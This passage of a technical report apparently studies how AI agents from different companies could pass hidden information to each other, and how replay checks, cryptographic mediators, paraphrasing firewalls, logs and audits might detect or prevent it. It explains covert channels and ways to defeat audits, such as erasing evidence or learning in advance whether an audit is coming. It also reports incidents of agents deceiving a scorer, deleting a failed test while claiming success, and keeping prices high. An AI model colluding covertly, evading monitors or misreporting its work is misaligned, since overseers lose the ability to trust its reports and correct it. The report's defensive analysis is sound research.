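An operator could avoid having to tolerate differences between runs by recording whatever causes them. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models repeatedly on Nvidia processors. The results were identical to the last bit when the type of processor, the weights, the software, the division of work between processors and the batch size all stayed the same. The batch size changes with traffic, so the operator has to record it at every step, but that adds only one number per step.

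The exceptions included some software for compressed models, which adds numbers in whatever order they arrive and gave results that varied from run to run. Where exact replay works and the operator has also committed to the seed, rounding no longer gives the sender any choice. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's design for verifiable AI services, uses exact replay to settle disputes because it only requires checking whether two outputs are equal.

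The verifier may not need the same processors that produced the messages. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia processors on an ordinary computer, and it reproduced every value compared in a small Qwen model. The program doesn't yet cover the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use.

Another option is software whose results don't depend on the batch size. According to Cankaya, one early version reduced throughput by about 20%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own version. Handling every request separately would also work, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues warn in *LLM-42* that this severely reduces throughput.

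### Proofs between companies

For all of these checks, the verifier needs the model's weights and the agent's input. A company that runs an open-weight model can check its own agent, but a seller who wanted to check the buyer's agent would have to see the buyer's demand forecast. The two companies could appoint a verifier that both trust. If they don't trust anyone enough, they might use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data.

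*Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. After a conversation, each agent would send an independent auditor two proofs. One would show how many tokens the agent had used, so that the company being billed could check the charge. The other would show that the agent's output came from the declared process. The auditor would not see the messages or the private inputs.

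The system Jing and Qi built and tested proves much less. It checks the format of each message, counts how many messages there are of each of eight types, and publishes a hash of every message. It doesn't count tokens, and no part of the proof involves running a model. Messages can be at most 64 bytes long, which is shorter than many sentences in a negotiation. The reported overhead of at most 4.14% is therefore little help in estimating the overhead of proving that a model wrote a message.

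The hashes could also reveal short messages. They contain no secret random value, so an auditor who suspects that a message says "Agreed" can hash that word and compare the result with the message's hash.

Proving that a model produced a text takes much longer than re-running the model. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 500-token negotiation would take about 15 days.

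In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) reduce the work by proving only part of the computation. They divided a run of Llama-2-70B, a model ten times as large, into 163 chunks and committed to the values passed between them. They then proved the chunks at the beginning and end and three others chosen at random. This took 21 minutes. Verification took 46 seconds and did not require a copy of the weights.

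However, if one of the 161 remaining candidates is wrong, a sample of three includes it only 1.9% of the time. Finding that error with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits. The random selection must also come from outside the operator's control. An operator that can calculate the selection from its own commitments can keep changing them until the sample misses the faulty chunk.

Lim and Yong convert a model to simpler arithmetic and prove how the converted version behaves. In one test, the two versions had the same most probable next token about 85% of the time, so a company would have to run the converted version for the proofs to apply to the messages. Lim and Yong also don't claim that their proofs keep the data secret.

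*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a proof that needs much less computation and takes less than a second. It shows that an agent's output closely matches a replay, without revealing either text to the auditor. But the proof covers only the comparison, so the auditor still has to trust that whoever performed the replay, either the agent or a trusted service, actually ran the model.

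### A harmful process can pass

Even an exact replay or a complete proof shows only that the declared model produced the output from the declared input. Suppose the buyer's agent has a private instruction to write "Deal" if it expects high demand and "Agreed" if it expects low demand. The model then gives the instructed word a probability close to 1, so almost any random number selects it. A verifier who re-runs the model with the same instruction gets the same word, so the check passes.

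A verifier who can read the private context may find this instruction, but a zero-knowledge proof would hide it from the auditor. A model trained to pass on information might not need an instruction. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme offers no protection if revealing its weights is the model's intended behaviour.

A verifier with the model and the context can also change the context and see which words in the messages change. Unlike Pandey and colleagues' auditor, this verifier has a trusted way to feed test records to the assistant. It can replace a high demand forecast with a low one while keeping the earlier messages and the random numbers the same. The buyer's task would explain a change in the quantity ordered, but not a change from "Agreed" to "Deal".

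### Who supplies the random numbers

An operator that chooses the random numbers can use them to choose the words. It can also generate several drafts with different numbers and send the one it prefers. A choice among 16 drafts can carry 4 bits, and the chosen draft will pass an exact replay. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted source that ties the numbers to each request, and a recorded limit on retries.

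Two companies could generate the seed together by each committing to a secret number before seeing the other's, then combining the two, so that neither could control the result. But the receiving company would then know the seed, and the estimate of 0.02 bits per token assumes that it doesn't. A third party could avoid this by giving the seed only to the sender and the verifier. The companies could also avoid random numbers by requiring each agent to always use the model's most probable word, although this would make the agents' wording less varied.

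### How many messages to check

A verifier can often find a repeated leak by checking a small share of the messages, provided the sender can't predict which ones will be checked. If 1% of messages contain hidden information, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the share is 0.1%, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance. Cankaya estimates that recomputing 3,200 long exchanges a day with a large model would take about three server processors, or at least 30 if they had to imitate another processor's rounding.

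Sampling gives little protection against a short leak. If the verifier checks 1% of messages, a sender that needs only one dishonest message goes undetected 99% of the time. To protect a one-bit secret, the company would have to check every message, preferably before releasing it. If checking a message is three to five times as fast as writing it, this would add roughly 20% to 33% to the computing time. Even then, a verifier that tolerates rounding errors might accept a message with one changed word.

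The verifier also has to know that the logged message is the one the agent sent. The July incident showed that an owner can't assume this. It is easier to confirm for messages between companies, because the receiver has its own copy of each one.

### Tools whose results cannot be replayed

Many agents search the web, query databases or place orders. The same search may return different results a month later, and repeating an order would buy the goods twice. The verifier therefore has to treat each tool's recorded result as part of the model's input. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording which tool the agent used, what it sent to the tool, what the tool returned and where the agent later used the result.

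An operator could invent a tool result that leads the model to write the message the operator wants. To prevent this, *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a signed receipt for each tool call and its result. Like the 1972 treaty authenticator, the scheme uses the same secret key to create and check a receipt, so anyone who can check one can also forge one. Companies that distrust each other would need digital signatures, which don't have this weakness.

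A result can be harmful even if its receipt is genuine. An agent may read a web page that an accomplice controls, or run a program whose output specifies which words to write. The replay would still succeed, because the page or the program's output is part of the input. The verifier would have to check this material for hidden instructions too, and a web page's wording can contain hidden information just as an agent's message can.

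## Mediated protocols that leave no room for hidden messages

A replay checks messages that an agent has already written, so a short leak can reach the other company before anyone finds it. Cryptographers have designed protocols that prevent participants from hiding messages. In *Collusion-Free Protocols*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) proved that such protocols exist for poker and many other games, even though hidden messages in ordinary secure protocols can be impossible to detect.

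### The trusted dealer as a standard

The proof starts from an imaginary game in which each player sits in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, and can communicate only with a trusted dealer. On its turn, a player tells the dealer its move or quits, and the dealer tells each player only what the rules entitle that player to know. A protocol is collusion-free if dishonest players who use it can achieve only what they could have achieved from the cages. More precisely, for any dishonest players in the real protocol, there must be caged players whose combined results no feasible test can distinguish from the real results.

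Ordinary secure computation lets several parties compute a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without showing each other their inputs. It protects honest parties even when all the dishonest ones work together, but it assumes that the dishonest ones can already talk to each other and doesn't try to stop them. Its messages also contain a lot of randomness, where dishonest parties can hide information. A cryptographic auction could therefore make bid rigging easier than an auction run by a trusted person would.

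A card game illustrates the difference. The dealer shows player 1 three cards, each equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 publicly guesses the colour of the first card, and then player 2 guesses the second. If the players are in cages and player 1 always guesses correctly, that guess reveals nothing about the second card, so player 2 is right half the time. If they can talk, both are right every time. A collusion-free protocol must prevent the second outcome.

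The players can still communicate through their moves. Player 1 could announce the second card's colour as its guess about the first. Player 2 would then always be right, but player 1 would be right only half the time. A collusion-free protocol allows this because the trusted dealer would also pass on the guess. Players can also agree on a strategy before the game and exchange information afterwards.

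### One valid message and sealed envelopes

Like the treaty remedy, Lepinski and colleagues' protocol allows only one valid message at each step. Secure protocols need randomness, which normally gives players a choice of messages, so this protocol generates all the randomness before the game begins.

Suppose companies A, B and C bid for a radio licence, and A and B want to collude. In the first phase, before the companies know what the licence is worth to them, they create the random numbers that their computers will use later. A and B can hide messages in this phase, but they have no valuations to share yet and could have talked beforehand anyway. In the second phase, their computers must use those numbers. Once A decides on a bid, C will accept only one message from A's computer and only one proof that it followed the rules. If A sends anything else, C stops the auction.

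This fails if B knows A's secret key, because A's proofs could then reveal private information to B. To stop A and B from agreeing on the key in advance, each company puts an unpredictable number for every other company in a sealed envelope, and nobody opens an envelope until all of them are on the table. A's key depends partly on a number from C that B never sees. Lepinski and colleagues proved that for some games, public messages alone are not enough. If A and B agree on all their random choices beforehand and then see the same messages, each can work out what the other knows.

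The protocol works for an open auction, in which everyone sees each bid immediately. But the theorem doesn't cover sealed bids, because it requires every move to be public. Each possible bid would produce a different encrypted message, and B could see which one A sent, whereas a trusted auctioneer would show B nothing. For the same reason, poker has a collusion-free protocol if everyone sees which of the five cards in a hand each player replaces, but not if everyone sees only how many.

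### A sealed bid through a mediator

Alwen, shelat and Visconti (2008) object in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* that sealed envelopes have no digital equivalent. Even physical envelopes would need strict control, since players could signal through an envelope's markings, delivery time or temperature. The companies in an auction may also be unable to meet before they know what they want to bid.

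Their alternative is to send every message through a mediator that adds fresh randomness, which drowns out anything hidden in the original. Suppose A bids $70 million:

1. A's computer makes a commitment to the bid, which hides the amount but prevents A from changing it later. It sends the commitment to the mediator and proves that it knows what is inside.
2. The mediator puts A's commitment inside a second commitment, made with its own random number, and sends only the second one to B.
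3. After the deadline, A opens its commitment to the mediator. The mediator tells B that the bid was $70 million and gives a zero-knowledge proof that this matches the commitment B received.

B never sees A's commitment or the random number A used to make it, so A can't hide a message in either. The amount can still carry information once B learns it, as the amount on Lampson's bill can.

Signatures need similar treatment because they can carry hidden messages, as the treaty case showed. The mediator keeps A's signature and proves to B that it has a valid one.

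In this simple version, the mediator learns the bid before B does. The paper also outlines a longer version that hides the bid from the mediator. A dishonest mediator could still let A and B talk freely through it, but it couldn't read an honest company's bid or change it unnoticed. This protection matters in a government auction, where bidders may worry that an insider will help a competitor.

A could also send B about 6 bits in a 64-round protocol by choosing the round in which to quit. *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2009) reduced this to one bit. When a company quits, the mediator sends dummy messages in its place, and the others learn only at the end that somebody quit. The protocol can also compute any joint result, so the companies could learn the winner and the price without seeing the losing bids. It requires a reliable way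 to establish the companies' public keys, either a trusted outside directory or a mediator that behaves honestly during the set-up.

Alwen, Katz and colleagues describe a real auction that would have suited this design. An Israeli health fund put competing insurers in separate rooms, searched them for phones and sent an auctioneer from room to room to collect bids. A server could have replaced the auctioneer, but the fund would still have needed to separate and search the bidders.

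### Firewalls that hold no secrets

A company may not want to share a mediator with its competitors. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015), in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, designed a device that one party can use alone. Their concern was that an attacker might have tampered with a user's computer so that it leaks secrets through messages that look normal. A reverse firewall sits between this computer and the outside world and modifies the messages passing through it. It must meet three requirements:

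- If the computer works correctly, the protocol still works.
- If an attacker has tampered with the computer, the protocol keeps the security it was designed to have.
- The computer can't leak information through the firewall.

The firewall sees only the user's messages and public information. ElGamal encryption, which Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz use in one of their protocols, shows how it can clean a message without being able to read it. An encrypted number m has two parts, (gʳ, m·hʳ), where g and h are public and the sender chooses r at random. A dishonest computer could hide information in its choice of r. The firewall chooses its own random number s and multiplies the two parts by gˢ and hˢ:

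(gʳ · gˢ, m·hʳ · hˢ) = (gʳ⁺ˢ, m·hʳ⁺ˢ).

The receiver still decrypts this to m, but r + s is completely random whatever r was. For example, if g = 2, h = 8, m = 4 and r = 2, the encrypted message is (4, 3), where each number is the remainder after dividing by 23. If the firewall chooses s = 5, it sends (13, 2), which also decrypts to 4. There are 11 choices of r, so the sender's choice could carry up to 3.5 bits before the firewall and nothing after it. Real systems use much larger numbers, so the firewall removes far more hidden capacity.

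The user doesn't have to trust the firewall with anything secret, because the protocol is secure without it as long as the computer works correctly. A company can put several firewalls from different suppliers in a row, and only one of them has to work correctly. *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs* (Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen, 2020) later extended the idea to joint computations among many parties.

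But a reverse firewall can't remove information from content it has to deliver, such as a bid, and it has to control the timing of messages separately.

### Rewording a negotiation

ElGamal encryption keeps the number m separate from the random number r, so the firewall can replace r without affecting m. Ordinary language has no such separation. A buyer's agent might write "Our offer is $40" or "We could perhaps do $40". A mediator that treats these as equivalent may hide the buyer's willingness to pay more. If it preserves the difference, a dishonest agent can send one bit through its choice of tone.

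The same is true of every distinction in meaning. Suppose the mediator replaces all the wording but keeps the price (one of the 28 whole-dollar amounts in the bike example), the tone (firm or tentative), and the reason (one of four). The agent can then choose among 224 messages, which can carry 7.8 bits. Dropping the tone and the reason would reduce the choice to 28 messages, but the agents could then negotiate only about price.

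Some choices about what a message means are arbitrary, and a mediator could make those itself. If eight delivery dates suit the buyer equally well, its agent's choice among them could carry 3 hidden bits. Tailor's protocol can use public random numbers to settle such ties, leaving the agent no choice. A checking program also rejects any message that doesn't match the required format, the public random numbers and the record of earlier messages. This applies the rule of one valid message to AI agents, but only where their owners can define in advance which answers are equally good, which they can't do for the price.

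The protocol's limit on leakage will be too low if it omits any channel the agents can still use. If each message can leak 0.5 bits through the agents' choices and another 0.1 bits through timing and tool use, six messages can leak at most 3.6 bits. In the strictest tests, a program trained to recover the hidden information did no better than guessing, but it did better in open tasks such as planning.

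### Tests with language models

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests of rewriting. Its firewalls protect a personal assistant that deals with outside agents, such as a travel agency's. In the first firewall, an LLM converts each incoming message into fixed fields, such as a room type and a price per night. A simple program then deletes any field or value that the format doesn't allow and replaces names with labels such as "hotel_3". A second firewall makes the user's private data less specific before the assistant sees it, so a home address becomes "the Paris area".

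The researchers tried 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. In privacy attacks, the outside agent tried to get the assistant to reveal unnecessary personal data. In security attacks, it tried to manipulate the assistant's decisions or make it misuse its tools. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the firewalls reduced the success rate of privacy attacks from 84% to 10% and of security attacks from 60% to 3%. The table shows how much each firewall contributed in the travel tests.

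| Protection for GPT-5 | Successful privacy attacks | Successful security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Less specific private data | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Fixed fields for incoming messages | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The firewalls did little harm to the assistants' work. In the travel privacy tests, the average rating of GPT-5's plans rose from 8.07 to 8.42, perhaps because the model had fewer distractions. The share of the user's requirements covered by Gemini 2.5 Pro's plans fell from 90.5% to 86.7%.

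These results are strong evidence that the protocol protects against manipulation, but they don't measure hidden exchanges, because the assistant was not cooperating with the outside agent. Two cooperating agents could still use the fields to pass hidden messages. A message that specifies one of 100 prices, one of four room types and one of 30 dates can carry 13.6 bits. The checking program also can't verify that a valid value is true. About three-quarters of the remaining successful security attacks manipulated the user's preferences, mostly by offering insurance products that fitted the format but that the user didn't need.

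Anwar and colleagues tested whether rewriting removes hidden information, using models they had trained to reason about coin flips in code words. Before rewriting, 92% of the benefit of this reasoning was available to the model that knew the code but not to an ordinary model. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the answer left much of this gap in place. A second paraphraser, also rewarded for closing the gap, nearly eliminated it.

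The second paraphraser did so by making the hidden content readable, but the original model could still use it. This would help an auditor, but it wouldn't stop the receiver from getting the information. The test also involved one simple task and a code the paraphraser had trained on. Anwar and colleagues warn that a paraphraser may remove legitimate reasoning.

A mediator that rewrites messages can also pass on its own traits. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's traits, even if the output has nothing to do with them. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase text. Training on the paraphrases increased another model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even though the researchers had strictly filtered out inaccurate paraphrases.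 *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing step-by-step solutions to maths problems didn't reliably stop traits from passing between models without also harming what the models learned.

Both experiments involved training on many examples, so they don't show that an agent could read a hidden message in a single paraphrase. But a company that trains its agents on old negotiations should know which model paraphrased them.

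### The costs of a mediator

A mediator that rewrites language must be trusted much more than a cryptographic one, because it has to read every message and can change an offer without either company noticing. The companies could compare their records afterwards, but if the mediator rewords every message, they would have to decide whether each difference matters. They could protect the most important terms by committing to prices and quantities separately, as in the sealed-bid auction, and letting the mediator reword only the explanation.

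An agent that checks the mediator's wording could catch mistakes, but it could also hide a message in its decisions to approve or reject that wording. If it may ask for up to three new versions, the number of requests (zero to three) can carry 2 bits. The company could instead check the wording with a separate program that has no access to the agent's private context.

Each company could run its own rewriter on outgoing messages, like a reverse firewall. The rewriter would see only messages that the counterpart was going to receive anyway. Using several rewriters in a row is less attractive than it is in cryptography, because each may lose some detail. If each preserves a given contract condition 98% of the time, three in a row preserve it only about 94% of the time.

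The delay depends on how much the mediator has to prove. Abdelnabi and colleagues' design needs one extra LLM call per firewall for each turn, and the checking program takes less than a millisecond. With a full cryptographic proof, Tailor's protocol takes a median of 27.5 seconds per message, or almost three minutes for six messages. This is acceptable for a supply contract but not for rapid trading. Proving only a random sample of messages reduces the delay for unsampled messages to 0.3 milliseconds, but it can miss a short leak, as replay can.

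These fields, like the fixed messages in the incident-routing test, don't suit every task. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that coding or open-ended collaboration would require more free text. Two companies arranging a purchase could use fixed fields for the offer and leave any unusual conditions to their lawyers.

A mediator can't control messages that don't pass through it. Lepinski and colleagues give winking and coughing as examples, and AI agents may be able to use a shared service, as OpenAI's agents did for their message board. A company can cut off an agent's other connections during a one-hour auction. This is harder with a purchasing agent that needs to search for prices and place orders all day, and the mediator would have to cover each of those connections.

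## Logs and outside auditors as grounds for trust between organisations

Few companies will put a mediator between their agents and everyone they deal with. Governments have so far made the simpler request that companies keep records of what their AI systems do and let outsiders check those records.

### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Three of its articles deal with logs, the records of events that a system creates automatically.

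| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever designs the system | The system must be able to record events throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. |
| 19 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
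| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control, also for at least six months |

Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Article 12 specifies in detail what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result. For other systems, the article describes only what the log is for, so it doesn't expressly require a copy of every message.

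Under Article 21, a provider must give the authorities access to its logs if they make a reasoned request. None of these articles gives another company the right to see them. A buyer that wants to read a supplier's logs after a dispute has to put that right in the contract.

These duties would have applied to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed these articles, along with the rest of sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, until 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028.

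Ordinary purchasing is not on the list of high-risk uses, so these rules would usually not require a log for the buyer's agent in the first section. They would probably require one for a recruitment agent that ranks candidates supplied by a job platform's agent.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The American arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. There is no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

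Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The companies therefore have to choose their auditors before the standards are due. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House may yet make the arrangement binding.

### What the records are for

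The logs the EU requires are meant to help people trace what a system did and notice when it becomes dangerous. They can also help establish who was responsible. Suppose a purchasing agent orders 10,000 parts instead of 1,000. A good log shows whether the agent misread the request, a stock database returned the wrong number or an employee approved the larger order. *Auditable Agents* (2026) warns that a log of prompts and tool names is not enough to establish responsibility if it omits approvals or who made each request, or if it isn't protected against later changes.

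Nothing in Articles 12, 19 and 26 makes a log evidence that agents did not collude. The accord's auditors monitor the safety of one company's models, while collusion involves two companies' agents. Anyone who presents a compliant log or a safety audit as proof that there was no hidden exchange has no basis for that claim in these rules.

### The case for keeping logs

Logs take little time to create and little space to store. A million negotiations of 500 tokens each fill about two gigabytes as plain text. *Auditable Agents* reports that checking actions before an agent carries them out adds less than ten milliseconds and produces a tamper-evident record as a by-product.

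Such a record can use a hash chain, in which every entry contains a hash of the one before it. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. The company could still rewrite the whole chain undetected unless it regularly gives the latest hash to an outsider. Two companies could exchange these hashes once a day with very little effort. A hash chain protects entries only after the system has stored them, so it wouldn't expose an entry that was false from the start, like those in the July incident.

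Auditors can also use logs to catch careless agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study by Transluce, an AI research organisation, of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of the sessions, or roughly 170, contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. In one example, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. Its written reasoning mentioned the deletion, so someone reading the log could catch it without advanced mathematics.

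Third, logs make it possible to investigate after something goes wrong, as it did in July. Investigators can also return to old logs with better tools or new suspicions. The EU's six-month minimum may be too short for this. If two suppliers' agents fixed prices for a year before anyone became suspicious, a company that kept logs for only six months would have lost the first half of the evidence.

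Reading logs can cost far more than keeping them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the reviewers of the July incident started with a limit of 40 million tokens per minute for their AI readers and needed 400 million by their last visit. Most companies will therefore read only a sample unless they have a reason to read more.

### Auditing an agent that can hide evidence

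Reading a sample may still be enough if the prospect of an audit keeps agents honest. Economists have long argued that rare inspections can deter misconduct when the penalty is large. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, examines whether this still works for AI agents that can hide what they did.

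The model has two players, a provider and an agent. The provider writes the agent's training objective, including the penalties, and commits to a lottery that determines how it will check the agent. The agent then chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also chooses how much effort to spend on hiding the violation. Some types of agent gain more than others from a violation.

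A simple version has the following payoff. Let g be what the agent gains from a violation compared with behaving, k the cost of hiding it, p the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit finds the evidence, and F the penalty. The agent's expected payoff from the violation is

g − k − p·d·F.

The agent behaves if this is zero or less for every way of hiding the violation. All the quantities are measured in points of the agent's objective, so the provider can impose a penalty far larger than any person could pay.

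Suppose F is 100 and an audit finds the evidence 90% of the time if the agent hides nothing. The agent can reduce this to 10% at a cost of 12. Of 100 agents, 80 would gain 10 from a violation and 20 would gain 40.

| | Audit chance of 10% | Audit chance of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10, hiding nothing | 1 | −17 |
| Gain of 10, hiding the violation | −3 | −5 |
| Gain of 40, hiding nothing | 31 | 13 |
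| Gain of 40, hiding the violation | 27 | 25 |
| Violations among the 100 agents | 100 | 20 |
| Violations found, on average | 9 | 0.6 |

When the chance of an audit is 10%, every agent breaks the rules and none hides it. Raising the chance to 30% deters the 80 agents with little to gain. The other 20 still profit from breaking the rules, but they now profit more by hiding it, so the chance of catching each one falls from 9% to 3%.

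The extra audits are worthwhile because they prevent 80 violations. But detected violations, the only ones the provider sees, fall by 93%, while actual violations fall by 80%. Gans and Holden also show that more auditing can increase the harm each remaining violator does to outsiders. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates how, since the agents broke in to learn how to deceive a scorer.

### Records the agent cannot alter

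Auditing every action would not deter the 20 agents in the example, because hiding a violation would still earn each of them 40 − 12 − 10 = 18 points. The provider could raise the penalty instead. To deter an agent, the chance of an audit must be at least

p ≥ (g − k) / (d·F)

for every way of hiding the violation. The table shows the resulting minimum for the agents that gain 40.

| What hiding does to the evidence | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 1,000 | Penalty of 10,000 |
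|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the agent can't alter the record | 44% | 4.4% | 0.44% |
| Reduces the chance of finding it to 10% | Impossible | 28% | 2.8% |
| Erases it | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

If the agent can't alter the record, it loses 12 points by hiding and achieves nothing, so the provider can rely on rare audits and a large penalty. If the agent can erase the evidence, d is zero, and the agent earns 28 points however large the penalty is. Gans and Holden prove that, in general, no penalty or audit rate can deter every type of agent if an agent loses less by erasing the evidence than it gains.

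The provider can then increase what an agent must give up to hide a violation, or reduce what the agent gains from one. For example, the provider could give an agent 30 points for stopping and reporting that its task is impossible. A violation would then gain the agent only 10 points more than behaving, so giving up 12 points to erase the evidence would no longer be worthwhile. An audit chance of just over 11% and a penalty of 100 points would deter agents from violating openly.

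The agent must also be unable to find out in advance whether it will be audited. Suppose it can give up 10 points to find out, and then breaks the rules, for a gain of 40 points, only when no audit is coming. If the chance of an audit is p, its expected gain is 40(1 − p) − 10, which stays positive until p reaches 75%. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the agent never breaks the rules when it would be audited. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore the easiest to defeat this way.

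Gans and Holden conclude that in July the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' observed attempts to alter it. They think the penalty was too small and the grading method was worth discovering because the provider had fixed it in advance. The agents expected to lose at most the credit for a task that many of them could not solve honestly, so cheating was no worse than stopping.

*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the same incident as a large group of agents responding to each other's behaviour, and puts more weight on which systems the agents could reach. In that model, an audit that agents expect is safe if they can't reach the record, because they then have nothing to gain from attacking it. The two explanations are compatible, since a bigger penalty would have made cheating less attractive and an unreachable record would have made it pointless to break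 into other systems to change the evidence. The model doesn't include learning, but the paper points out that agents would take the risk of detection less seriously after seeing others break the rules for days without consequences.

The penalties in Gans and Holden's model work only if training makes the agent prefer to avoid them. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty need not change an agent's preferences, and that an agent may give up little by hiding if it uses the provider's computers. The model also assumes that the agent understands the audit lottery.

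Unalterable records help with violations that leave evidence, such as a deleted test or the use of a stolen password. They don't help with the kind of hidden exchange described in the 2026 theorem, because it looks like honest work even in a perfect log. The auditor's position is then similar to the one in the bottom row of the table, even though nobody has erased anything.

### What a clean audit tells another company

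Suppose a seller receives a clean audit report about a buyer's agent. Suppose also that 2% of such agents commit careless misconduct, and that the audit catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest agents. The clean report then lowers the risk of careless misconduct from 2% to about 0.2%. This is a good reason to prefer an audited partner, but the report does not change the risk of an undetectable hidden exchange.

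The seller also needs to know who chose the sample. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a method in which a company commits to its records before a random draw selects some for inspection. If the chance of detection is 10%, a penalty of nine times the gain from cheating is enough to deter it. If the buyer can secretly run the draw five times and present the best result, the chance of detection falls to 1 in 100,000 and the penalty has to be 99,999 times the gain. The draw also can't select records that the buyer left out. The seller can partly check for this by comparing the buyer's log with its own copies of their messages.

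When two companies' agents negotiate a price, the buyer's log covers only one side of the negotiation. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which examines agents deployed across organisations, no single log captures all the reasoning behind a decision that several agents contributed to. An auditor would need both companies' records to reconstruct why the agents agreed on the price.

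Gans and Holden's result also doesn't apply directly between two companies. In their model, the provider wants the agent to behave and writes its objective accordingly. The seller doesn't write the objective for the buyer's agent and may not know what that objective rewards. If the buyer wants to collude with a competitor, its own penalties and audits offer outsiders no protection.

Agents may also keep prices high without exchanging hidden messages. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested pricing agents in a market with two sellers under three kinds of oversight: passive logging, one chance to revise a price, and a veto. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, but GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above that level under all three. An auditor could therefore find no agreement on prices in a complete and accurate log of such a market, even though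 customers were paying too much.

An audit also goes out of date. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in its monitoring, but neither organisation has verified the fixes. Another company can rely on the audit for what the researchers tested, but it has only OpenAI's word for what changed afterwards.

### Two auditor's statements

An audit statement is useful to another company only if it makes clear what the auditor looked for and how much the method could have missed. The evidence could support the following statement about an imaginary buyer:

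> In September, the buyer's purchasing agent held 10,000 conversations with suppliers. The buyer committed to its full message log before we drew a random sample of 500 conversations. The agent had no permission to change the log, and the sampled messages matched the suppliers' copies. We looked for open disclosure of confidential data and unauthorised use of tools. Our method catches 90% of known examples and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. It flagged five conversations, and we found an innocent explanation for each. If 1% of all conversations had contained such misconduct, we would have had about a 99% chance of flagging at least one of them. We did not assess whether the agents passed information through their choice of words, prices or timing, and we give no opinion on it. The responsible auditor has signed this statement.

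The evidence could not support this one:

> We read all 10,000 conversations between the buyer's agent and its suppliers and found no sign of collusion. We therefore certify that the agents exchanged no hidden information and that other companies can safely deal with the buyer's agent.

The auditor who wrote the second statement read twenty times as many conversations. The first sentence may be true, but the conclusion after "therefore" doesn't follow, because a hidden exchange could have left nothing for the auditor to find. The promise about future dealings is also unsupported, because the buyer could change its agent's model or instructions the next day.

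An auditor could make a stronger statement if the companies had set up controls on the messages before the conversation began. With a fixed format like the one in the incident-routing test, the auditor could measure the error rate and state the most each message could have leaked. By replaying the model, the auditor could state how closely the messages matched the committed random numbers.
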